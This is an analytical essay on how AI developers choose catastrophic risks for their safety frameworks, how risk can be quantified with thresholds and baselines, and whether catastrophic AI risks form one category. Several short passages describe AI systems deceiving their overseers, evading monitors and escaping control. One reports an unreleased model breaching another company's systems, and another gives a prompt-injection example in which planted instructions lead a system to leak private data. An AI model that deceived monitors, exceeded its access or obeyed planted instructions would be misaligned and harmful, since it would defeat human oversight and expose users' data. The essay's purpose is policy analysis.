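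Concentration of power fails at least two criteria. The risk is hard to measure by testing a model. A test can show that the model recognizes faces or writes propaganda, but how close a government is to permanent rule also depends on the courts, the police and the army. The risk also fails on severity if nobody dies and the economy stays intact. Whether it is new is debatable. Dictators have never needed AI to seize power, but one could argue that AI lets a much smaller group do so by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. The permanence of the regime is what makes this risk so alarming, but it only helps the risk meet the final criterion.

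Under the EU Code, the biological attack and the loss of control are among the four specified risks, so signatories have to assess them without further selection. Concentration of power is not one of the four, but the Code mentions it as an example of a risk to consider. A signatory could argue that it meets the legal definition because it depends on advanced capabilities, affects fundamental rights across the market and spreads wherever governments and companies adopt the model. It also has five of the six contributing characteristics, all but high velocity. For example, a small group can bring it about, it is hard to reverse, and a government without opposition could ignore many other dangers.

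The Code thus leaves the decision to select the risk largely to the developer. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company uses to comply with the Code, currently covers only the four specified risks. The framework includes election interference under harmful manipulation, so OpenAI does consider one way someone might take power. A government that openly bought AI surveillance and never held another election would be harder to fit under any of the four.

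### Persuasion and other harms that drop out

In 2023, persuasion was one of the four categories OpenAI tracked, out of concern that models could change people's beliefs on a large scale, for instance before an election. The 2025 revision removed persuasion, which, unlike nuclear weapons, did not become a Research Category. OpenAI wrote that its framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not go through the five criteria one by one.

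Severity is the most obvious obstacle. An election decided by AI-generated lies might kill no one and cost little, and if it led to a war, the deaths would come much later and have many other causes. Measurement is also difficult, because researchers can test whether a conversation with a model changes someone's mind, but the result doesn't show whether a million such conversations, with opponents using the same models, would change who governs.

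Other slow or diffuse harms face the same obstacles. Of the five risks that the MIT panel rated most severe, two (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks) correspond fairly well to OpenAI's tracked areas. The other three (competitive dynamics, power centralization and false information) depend mostly on how companies, governments and voters behave, which no test of a single model can show. The selection of risks therefore partly reflects what developers can measure. Supporters of the criteria would defend this on the grounds that a developer can't promise to stop at a certain level of danger if it can't tell when a model has reached it, and that a promise nobody can check may give false reassurance.

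That argument justifies keeping a risk off a list of capability thresholds, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Readers who treat the list as a ranking of the worst AI dangers will underrate risks that are hard to test for.

OpenAI has since brought persuasion back into its published policies because of European law. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three and divides each into three tiers. It has no developed tiers for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

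Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction from OpenAI in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" at which models need special safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) also sharpened the definitions of these levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The two developers assessed much the same danger within six months and reached different conclusions, so the choice of criteria, or how a company interprets them, affects which risks are listed.

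### What outsiders can learn about exclusions

When a framework omits a risk, outsiders need to know whether the developer examined and rejected it or never considered it. In its December 2025 assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the organization SaferAI examined how much developers disclose about such matters. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how developers classify known risks, look for unknown ones, and model how each could cause harm.

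The median score for identifying risks was 16 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve developers would have scored 47 percent. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and tended to work from predefined categories, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. SaferAI found commitments that had become weaker or vaguer between versions without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a lowered standard without a record of the changes and the reasons for them.

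By that measure, OpenAI handled its 2025 exclusions better than it might have. It published a change log and explained why it moved nuclear weapons and removed persuasion, though it explained the latter only briefly. The scores need some caution because they reflect what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do, and because several frameworks have changed since.

The law may also give developers a reason to keep their lists of risks short. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so a developer that makes fewer commitments has fewer it can be fined for breaking, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk and the EU's four specified risks limit how much a developer can leave out, but neither requires commitments about concentration of power.

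### The developers' reply

Developers answer that other policies still cover the risks missing from the short list. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers have general policies for a wide range of risks, and the frameworks only add scrutiny for the most extreme ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that apply to persuasion outside the framework: the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI also supports technical standards and state laws for labeling where content comes from, arguing that many problems of persuasion need society-wide solutions.

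The reply is fairly convincing for influence operations. Investigators can find a network of fake accounts and shut it down, and they learn more from watching real campaigns than from testing a model in advance. But a usage policy lacks the strongest part of the framework, the commitment not to release a model until its safeguards are good enough. The policy takes effect once people are already using the model, and by then a very persuasive model might have done much of its damage.

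The reply works least well for concentration of power. Usage policies restrain customers, but the group that gains too much power might be the developer itself or a government it can't refuse. A company can't credibly police that risk alone, so leaving it to other policies only helps if some of them are laws that bind the company too.

### The frameworks in late 2026

OpenAI now has two schemes for selecting risks, the four risks in its Frontier Governance Framework and the five criteria in its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

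The five criteria may not last, because OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company's models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. An unreleased OpenAI model had also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

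Some of the new safeguards apply regardless of which risk a model poses. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of any model at least as capable as its Sol model whenever it trains the model by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good results) or evaluates it with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, arranges safeguards by stage: containment during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Safeguards that apply to every powerful model also help against dangers that no list includes, if monitors can recognize them. They would do little about harm from a government using a model exactly as the developer intended.

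OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about the risk. In September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. A safety case could replace the fixed list with a broader argument, but its writers would still have to choose which dangers to cover.

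OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, still assesses the model in the three tracked areas of April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind made a smaller change in version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, adding "tracked capability levels" in some areas alongside its critical ones. Its framework therefore has more than one grade of concern. OpenAI had partly given up such grading a year earlier, when it dropped its lower levels.

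## Estimating probabilities and losses and comparing them with a tolerable level

A developer that has put biological attacks on its short list still has to decide how much extra risk is too much. To answer this kind of question, engineers who work on dams, aircraft and nuclear plants estimate how often a failure will happen and how much harm it will do, then compare the result with a limit a regulator has set in advance. Several research groups have recently tried to do the same for AI.

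### The case for probabilities and losses

A 1 percent chance per year means the same thing for a flood as for a cyberattack, whereas the meaning of a 4 on a severity scale depends on how the scale defines it. Two agencies that estimate expected deaths per year can compare their results even if they have not agreed on a common scale. Events can also show that an estimate was wrong. If analysts predict ten successful attacks on hospitals a year and fifty happen, they know to revise their model.

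A developer can't judge from tests of an AI model's abilities whether its safeguards are good enough. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a developer who never measures risk can't know how much a safeguard reduces it. A filter that stops 90 percent of dangerous requests may be enough if two people a year would attempt an attack, but far too weak if two thousand would.

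This approach is modeled on the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees, which are now standard. An event tree traces what could happen after an initial fault. A fault tree works backward from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. There were too few reactor meltdowns to calculate a rate from, but pumps and valves fail often enough to measure, and analysts could combine those failure rates to estimate the risk for the whole plant. Supporters hope to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes in the same way, from steps that people can test or observe.

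### A worked example

Suppose that someone attempts a certain type of attack twice a year, that 1 percent of attempts succeed, and that each success kills 10,000 people. Then

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance of success × deaths per success = 2 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 200.

If help from an AI model raises the chance of success to 1.5 percent, expected deaths rise to 300 a year.

A regulator could limit either the total risk or the risk the model adds. If the limit on total risk is 250 deaths a year, the developer can't release the model until safeguards bring the chance of success down to 1.25 percent. If the limit on added risk is 120 deaths a year, the developer can release the model, because it adds only 100. If the limits were instead 400 for total risk and 50 for added risk, the model would meet the first but exceed the second.

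An average of 300 deaths a year also doesn't show how the deaths are spread over time. In this example, nobody dies in most years, and about once every 33 years an attack kills 10,000 people. Many people would consider that worse than 300 accidents a year that each kill one person, because a disaster on that scale can overwhelm hospitals and bring down governments.

### Frequency curves and the limits for dams

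Safety engineers use an *F/N diagram* to show the frequency and size of accidents separately. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are usually logarithmic. The regulator draws a limit line across the diagram, and the curve for a plant or dam has to stay below it everywhere. An operator therefore can't offset a high chance of a massive disaster by having very few small accidents.

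The US Army Corps of Engineers uses such a line in its 2014 regulation on dam safety. For existing dams, failures that kill at least one person may happen at most once in 1,000 years. The allowed frequency falls tenfold with every tenfold increase in deaths, reaching once in a million years for failures that kill at least 1,000. For rare failures that could kill more than 1,000 people, the Corps relies on an official review of the benefits and risks instead of the line alone.

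Other industries set limits in other units. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a US aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two such limits and require risks between them to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators must keep adding safety measures until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

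The attack in the worked example would fail the dam standard by a wide margin. If we extend the Corps' line to 10,000 deaths, it allows one event of that size in 10 million years, but the attack succeeds about once in 50 years even without AI. The line applies to one dam and the attack rate covers the whole world, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. But even 1,000 dams exactly at the limit would together produce such a disaster only once in 10,000 years.

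The danger is intolerable by that standard even before anyone builds the AI model. A strict limit on total risk would therefore rule out every model, including one that gave attackers no help. A dam's owner can also reinforce the dam or empty the reservoir, but no single organization is in charge of the worldwide risk of attack.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Probabilistic risk assessment* is the general name for methods developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns them into a procedure for AI systems, with a spreadsheet that guides assessors through it.

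The assessors first choose a period, such as one or five years, and describe the system and its safeguards. They then go through a list of the system's characteristics in four categories: its capabilities; its knowledge of dangerous subjects; its *affordances*, meaning the access and connections that let it act; and the parts of society or nature that it could harm. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm would become possible. They consider both a system that does something dangerous well and one that does something useful badly. A more thorough assessment also covers pairs of items, such as coding skill combined with internet access.

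Next, the assessors trace pathways from these characteristics to harm, working forward from the system and backward from the harm. In one example from the paper, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in the files an AI system consults. The system takes in the document, later follows the instructions while answering an ordinary question, and sends private data to an outsider.

The assessors then rate the severity of each pathway's outcome on a six-level scale. The table gives the minimum number of deaths and the minimum financial loss for each level. The full scale also covers jobs, the environment, international relations and social disruption.

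| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 Severe | 700 | $7 billion | The September 11 attacks |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

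The gap in deaths between adjacent levels grows from a factor of about 20 between the lowest two to more than 140 between the highest two. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this progression because harm from AI can cascade through society. The $40 billion at level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion, which would fit the levels on either side much better.

Likelihood has nine levels. Level 8 covers chances of 1 in 10 or more, and each level below it covers chances ten times smaller, down to level 0 for the practically impossible. The assessors estimate the chance of each step in a pathway to disaster, then multiply them. Suppose they put the chance that a system has a dangerous ability at 50 percent, the chance that someone then misuses it at 10 percent, and the chance that the misuse leads to disaster at 4 percent. The chance of the whole pathway is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.002, or 1 in 500,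 which is likelihood level 6.

A lookup table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. If the pathway ends in the biological attack from the earlier example, with 20,000 deaths, its severity is 3 and its risk level is 5. If an assessor took the apparent misprint literally, the attack's cost of about $40 billion would raise the severity to 4 and the risk level to 6. A disaster that kills at least 500 million people also has a risk level of 6 when its probability is only between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million.

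The final report shows the highest risk level in each group of characteristics, because an average could hide one very dangerous pathway among many harmless ones. If the assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest well-argued estimate. These rules suit finding the worst dangers, but they don't produce a total. If ten independent pathways each have a 1 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is almost 10 percent, but the highest single value is still 1 percent. A regulator therefore couldn't compare the result directly with a limit on total risk.

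Wisakanto and colleagues accept that such estimates are imprecise and hard to validate, but argue that for global catastrophes an order of magnitude is often enough. If a disaster would kill 500 million people and its probability is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected toll is between 50,000 and 5 million. A government would have good reason to act anywhere in that range. But if it had estimates this wide for two dangers and money to deal with only one, they might not help it choose.

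### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, several of them from SaferAI, estimated losses from cyberattacks in dollars. They built nine models, one for each type of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

To estimate the chance of success, the team broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the model multiplies the probabilities of each step working given that the previous one worked. Small improvements at each step can therefore greatly increase the overall chance of success. An attack with five steps that each work 60 percent of the time succeeds in about 8 percent of cases. If AI raises the chance for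 each step to 70 percent, the attack succeeds in about 17 percent of cases.

The team based its inputs for a baseline world, in which AI gives attackers negligible help, on police and government data, security company reports and case studies, and a specialist checked each model. To estimate the effect of AI, the team linked the factors to two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking-contest tasks) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried this with Cybench alone. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given task.

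The experts did this for only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. The team therefore also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts and produce estimates for every attack type. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. The team then used *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeatedly draws random values from the estimated ranges and calculates the yearly loss each time, to produce a range of possible losses.

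In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks. In some models AI raised losses by bringing in more attackers, and in others by making attacks more successful or more damaging.

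Expected losses fell in the other two models, for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The fall was also partly statistical. The baseline ranges included a small chance of enormous losses, which raised the average, and the language model often gave narrower ranges without those extremes. The average could therefore drop even where the language model predicted that AI would make little difference.

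Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Human experts' estimates of the increase in ransomware losses were in some cases more than ten times the simulated estimates. The results are also a year old, and AI systems have become much better at hacking since then. The scenario in which AI solves every benchmark task is therefore probably more relevant now.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, criticize models of AI risk more generally because most treat their inputs as independent, and modelers rarely justify this. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related. Suppose an attack requires two steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of working if the AI turns out to be good and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. If those two cases are equally likely, each step works half the time on average, so an analyst who assumed independence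 would put the attack's chance of success at 25 percent. The correct figure is 41 percent, the average of 81 percent and 1 percent.

A *Bayesian network* can represent such links. It is a diagram of variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that lead into it. Murray and colleagues use one for each attack. Jackson and some co-authors have proposed a broader network that includes defenses as well as attackers and estimates the chance that harm exceeds a set limit, but it follows individual attacks in less detail. Standard Bayesian networks can't represent loops, such as defenders responding to a new attack and attackers responding to the new defense.

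### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as the 120 added deaths a year in the worked example. The *capability thresholds* that developers set for the risks on their short lists are limits on a model's abilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Koessler and colleagues advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

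They gave several reasons for starting from risk. Harm is what society cares about, and a limit on it lets a company apply the same standard to cyberattacks and bioweapons. A capability threshold that nobody has linked to harm may be very strict for one danger and lax for another. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

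They did not rely on risk thresholds alone because estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable. A company that has to stay below a risk threshold also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Testers can measure a model's abilities more reliably than its risk, but ability is only a rough guide to risk, which also depends on who uses the model and how well society has prepared.

In the worked example, a limit of 120 added deaths a year allows attackers' chance of success to rise from 1 percent to 1.6 percent. Experts would then work out what score on a test of biological skills indicates that a model could help attackers that much, and that score would become the capability threshold. The developer would then only have to run the test on each new model. Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform these decisions without determining them automatically, and to carry more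 weight as estimates improve.

The same ability can produce very different amounts of risk depending on who has access to the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by multiplying the added harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, lower if only vetted users can, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose the factor is 0.3 for vetted users and 3 for a downloadable model. The model that adds 100 deaths a year with ordinary public access would then add 30 if only vetted users had access, which is within the limit of 120, and 300 if it were downloadable, which is over it.

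### Thresholds in practice

As of late 2026, developers have followed only part of this advice. They rely on capability thresholds, but mostly without basing them on a stated level of tolerable risk. In February 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* described capability thresholds as a compromise, because they are more closely related to harm than the computing power used in training and easier to apply than limits on risk, for which AI lacks the accident data that aviation has. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues found that thresholds were still largely qualitative or about capabilities. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the concern but do not specify how much help is too much.

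In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared three leading developers' thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, such as carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target without human help. Google DeepMind's applies when a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which has the form of a risk limit but includes no number. Anthropic had left its threshold undecided and dropped the category in February 2026, although it continued to test for the ability.

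Developers say equally little about how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer a score of 7 percent for setting a risk tolerance. That company had described dangerous levels of capability but never stated what probability or amount of harm it would accept. OpenAI comes closer to stating a tolerance with the estimates of probability and severity in its Frontier Governance Framework.

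The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts haven't agreed on any. California's law specifies an amount of harm but not a tolerable probability of that harm.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows that experts were far from agreeing on such numbers. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, conducted the survey with researchers at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In autumn 2024, 166 of 379 invited experts rated their agreement with up to 98 statements. A public consultation ran alongside the survey.

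Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. Most thought companies should disclose publicly when a model crosses a threshold. Participants also worried that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit.

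The experts supported thresholds in general more than any method of setting them. They disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold, how many tiers there should be, and what role computing power should play. Some questioned whether thresholds were a suitable tool. The questionnaire had no direct question about this, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its wording may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

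### Which of the three cases analysts can model

The AI-assisted biological attack suits this method best. It has identifiable steps, researchers can test how much a model helps novices with some of them, and epidemiologists can estimate the deaths from a given pathogen. But very few people have attempted such attacks, so estimates of the number of attempts and their chance of success are largely guesswork. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological risk, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold, though the exercise was useful for identifying what evidence was missing. They did produce illustrative estimates for cyberattacks, where there is far more data. The FBI, for example, received 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024 alone.

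A sudden loss of control is harder to model because an AI system, unlike a faulty valve, may look for ways around its safeguards. A system that has learned to deceive one monitor may well deceive the next, so analysts can't treat the monitors as independent barriers. They also can't list every way the system might fail. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

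Anterola and colleagues gave up on estimating expected harm from AI systems that automate AI research, which is one possible route to a loss of control. They propose instead measuring the pace of AI progress, establishing its normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. This gives regulators something to measure, but not an estimate of how likely a disaster is or how many people it would kill.

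A lasting concentration of power is the hardest of the three to estimate. Historians can count coups and estimate how often they succeed, but there is no record of regimes that used advanced AI to make themselves permanent. The probability also depends on how courts, soldiers and voters respond, and publishing an estimate might change their response. The loss is also difficult to rate because the main severity table of Wisakanto and colleagues has no row for political freedom. A separate table of examples lists "unprecedented levels of social control and oppression" at level 5, so assessors could still rate the loss by analogy rather than by a count.

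### Fixed baselines and marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk that an AI model adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. Developers have good reasons to focus on it. If a rival's free model already gives attackers the same help, keeping a new model off the market may prevent little harm. It also seems unfair to hold one company responsible for dangers that predate its product.

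Marginal risk can also be easier to estimate than the total. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. AI could add $50 billion a year and the total would still be well within that range, so a regulator who watched only the total might never notice the increase.

The main objection is that total risk can keep rising even if every model passes. Suppose each new model in the worked example is allowed to add up to 120 expected deaths a year to what earlier models made possible, and five models in a row each raise the chance of success by half a percentage point. Each model passes because it adds only 100 expected deaths a year, but together they raise the expected annual toll from 200 to 700.

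A fixed baseline prevents this. If developers compare every model with the world before AI, the second model in the series counts as adding 200 deaths a year and fails. Meta and OpenAI do something similar when they ask whether an outcome was achievable with the tools available in 2021. But Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines and apply marginal risk inconsistently, so two companies could report different added risks for equally dangerous models.

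Fixed baselines also become harder to use over time. Defenses improve and laboratory equipment gets cheaper, so part of any change since 2021 has nothing to do with AI. Jackson and colleagues add that as attackers adopt AI, there will be fewer attacks without it for comparison. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and measure how well they perform with and without a model's help. Such studies can show how AI affects a particular skill, but not how many people would attempt an attack.

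A regulator could combine the two approaches by capping the total and limiting how much each model may add. In the worked example, a cap of 400 deaths a year would allow 200 more than the original baseline, which two models adding 100 each would use up. Someone would then have to decide whether the first two developers to release a model may keep the whole allowance or must give up part of it when a third arrives. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers on how much risk is acceptable. The need to divide that risk among competitors is another reason not to leave the decision to the companies.

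## Whether catastrophic AI risks form one category

Many researchers and officials speak of catastrophic AI risk as one danger, with one probability and perhaps one remedy. A regulator that caps total expected deaths from AI also treats it this way, since the cap adds deaths from an engineered pandemic to deaths from a loss of control. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Critics reply that the phrase "catastrophic AI risk" groups dangers that have little in common except their size.

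The dispute is hard to follow because people mix up three questions: whether the risks share a cause, whether they could do similar harm, and whether one institution should manage them. The answer can be yes to one and no to another. Floods and earthquakes have different causes, but they can do similar damage, and the same emergency agency may respond to both. Traffic accidents and exhaust fumes both come from cars, but road engineers deal with the accidents and environmental regulators with the fumes.

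### The case for one category

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) made an early case for treating catastrophic AI risks as one category in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety. They trace the danger to four sources: malicious use, a race between companies or countries, accidents inside organizations, and "rogue" AI systems that people cannot control. They argue that all four come from a technology that may soon be as destructive as nuclear weapons, and call for action before the harm occurs.

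The same few models could contribute to several disasters. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so one safeguard on that model can reduce several risks. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and protect it from theft. The MIT panel's answers fit this argument. Its median rating of responsibility for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all 24 risks.

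Considering the risks together can also change which safeguards look worthwhile. Suppose that biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control each carry an expected loss of $20 billion a year, and that a $5 billion security program would cut each loss by a tenth. An agency responsible for all three risks would count a benefit of $6 billion and approve the program, while an agency responsible for only one would count $2 billion and reject it.

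Supporters add that irreversible harm calls for prevention whatever its cause, since nobody can learn from a disaster that ends human history. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on luck with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. They also cite the omicron variant of Covid-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection, leaving little time to devise a defense.

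If one technology is the source of these risks and waiting is too dangerous, a single authority over that technology looks attractive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities but let people keep using current, safe applications. It is meant to prevent misuse, geopolitical instability and a misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human). *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar legal argument that states have an international obligation to regulate AI.

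Treating catastrophic AI risks as one category makes the most sense when the remedy is a halt to building new models, because a model that nobody builds can't help a terrorist, escape its developers or keep a dictator in power. A halt would do much less about harm from models already in use, and most other remedies address fewer of these risks.

### Different causes, different remedies

The remedies that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for their four sources overlap very little.

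| Source | Kind of cause | Example | Proposed remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists make a pathogen with an AI model's help | Better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Structural | Armies hand decisions to automated weapons | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
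| Organizational risks | Accidental | A company leaks a dangerous model | Audits, several layers of defense, information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | An AI system deceives the people in charge of it | Research on how to keep AI systems controllable |

Better biosecurity does not help prevent an AI system from deceiving its developers, and a remedy for one risk could make another worse. Public control of general-purpose AI might end a race between companies, but it would also give a government better tools for censorship and mass surveillance, which Hendrycks and colleagues list among the catastrophic uses of AI.

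The risks differ in their evidence as much as in their remedies. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that scams, blackmail and some cyber misuse are already happening, although systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. Researchers can improve those data by counting cases, but they can't do the same for a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship because there have been no cases.

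The MIT panel's estimates give some support to the view that ordinary safeguards work better on some risks than on others. With pragmatic mitigations, the expected chance of catastrophe fell below 10 percent for misalignment and competitive dynamics, but stayed above that level for power centralization, inequality and environmental harm. In their comments, panelists attributed much of this persistence to economic and political structures. One described inequality as deeply entrenched and expected AI to create wealth for its owners while other people lose their jobs, which is a problem that a developer's safety team can't fix. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests competition policy and labor protections alongside technical measures.

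But the 10 percent line doesn't separate technical risks from social ones. Safeguards on models should reduce the risks from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks, yet both estimates stayed above the line. Competitive dynamics is a social problem, and its estimate fell by more than half. Estimates for the other risks also fell by fairly similar proportions, about 47 percent for misalignment, 44 percent for dangerous capabilities and 39 percent for power centralization. The panelists may also have imagined different safeguards for each risk, so their explanations are better evidence for separate remedies than their numbers are.

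The panel also gave "governance actors" high responsibility for nearly every risk, but the survey used that term for governments, regulators and standards bodies alike. The group could include both a competition authority and a body that writes safety standards for models, so the ratings don't show which institution should act on each risk, or whether a single one should handle them all.

### One number for several dangers

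People in the field often summarize the danger as *P(doom)*, a personal estimate of the probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. Two people with the same P(doom) can have opposite priorities. Suppose one puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 9 percent and the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 1 percent, while the other reverses the figures. If the two disasters can't both happen, both people have a P(doom) of 10 percent, but the first would spend money on controlling AI systems and the second on vaccines.

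Experts mean different things by catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people wrongly attribute it to rogue AI rather than to slow structural harms that accumulate. Another considered "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" a more pressing current risk than an evil AI. An average of estimates from experts who differ in this way would have no clear meaning.

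A single label also makes it easy to treat evidence for one danger as evidence for another. In 2022, researchers took an AI system for designing safe drugs and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The experiment, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe, is evidence about misuse. It has no bearing on whether an AI system would try to gain power for itself, but someone who hears that there is strong evidence for "catastrophic AI risk" may come to believe that both dangers are well supported.

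Treating catastrophic AI risks as one category can also make criticism of one risk seem to apply to the others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the argument that advanced AI systems would seek power, which it describes as one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI. It contends that the arguments should be as strong as the policy interest they have attracted, citing the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, received in 2024 for work on existential risk. If the challenge succeeds, it weakens the case for preparing against rogue AI but does not affect the case for screening synthetic DNA orders.

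Some people use the label "catastrophic risk" to exclude very different risks as a group. *Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of AI safety risks in India, excludes existential and catastrophic risks as speculative under the country's current conditions. These include both a self-improving system that escapes human oversight and a decline in memory and reasoning over decades as people leave more of their thinking to AI. An education ministry could reasonably want to study the decline even if it considered the escape far-fetched.

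### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

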